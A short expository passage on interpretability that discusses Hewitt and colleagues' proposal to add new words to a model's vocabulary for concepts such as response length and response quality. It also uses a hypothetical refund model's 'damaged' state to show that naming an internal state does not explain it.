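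Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary words may be able to describe any concept if the description is long enough, but they think such descriptions would be too clumsy to combine with other ideas. They also doubt that larger models will come to share our concepts, because models that surpass people will probably rely on concepts that people lack. As a demonstration, they added new words to a model's vocabulary without changing its weights. One controls the length of responses, and another stands for what the model treats as a good response.

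Renaming a state avoids a false claim about it but does not explain the state. If we call the refund model's state "damaged_M", we still have to find out whether it covers a dented box or a missing plug, and which decisions it affects. It might mean that the customer could not use the item as it arrived. That is a sensible ground for a refund, but a test only for the employees' idea of damage would count it as a failure.
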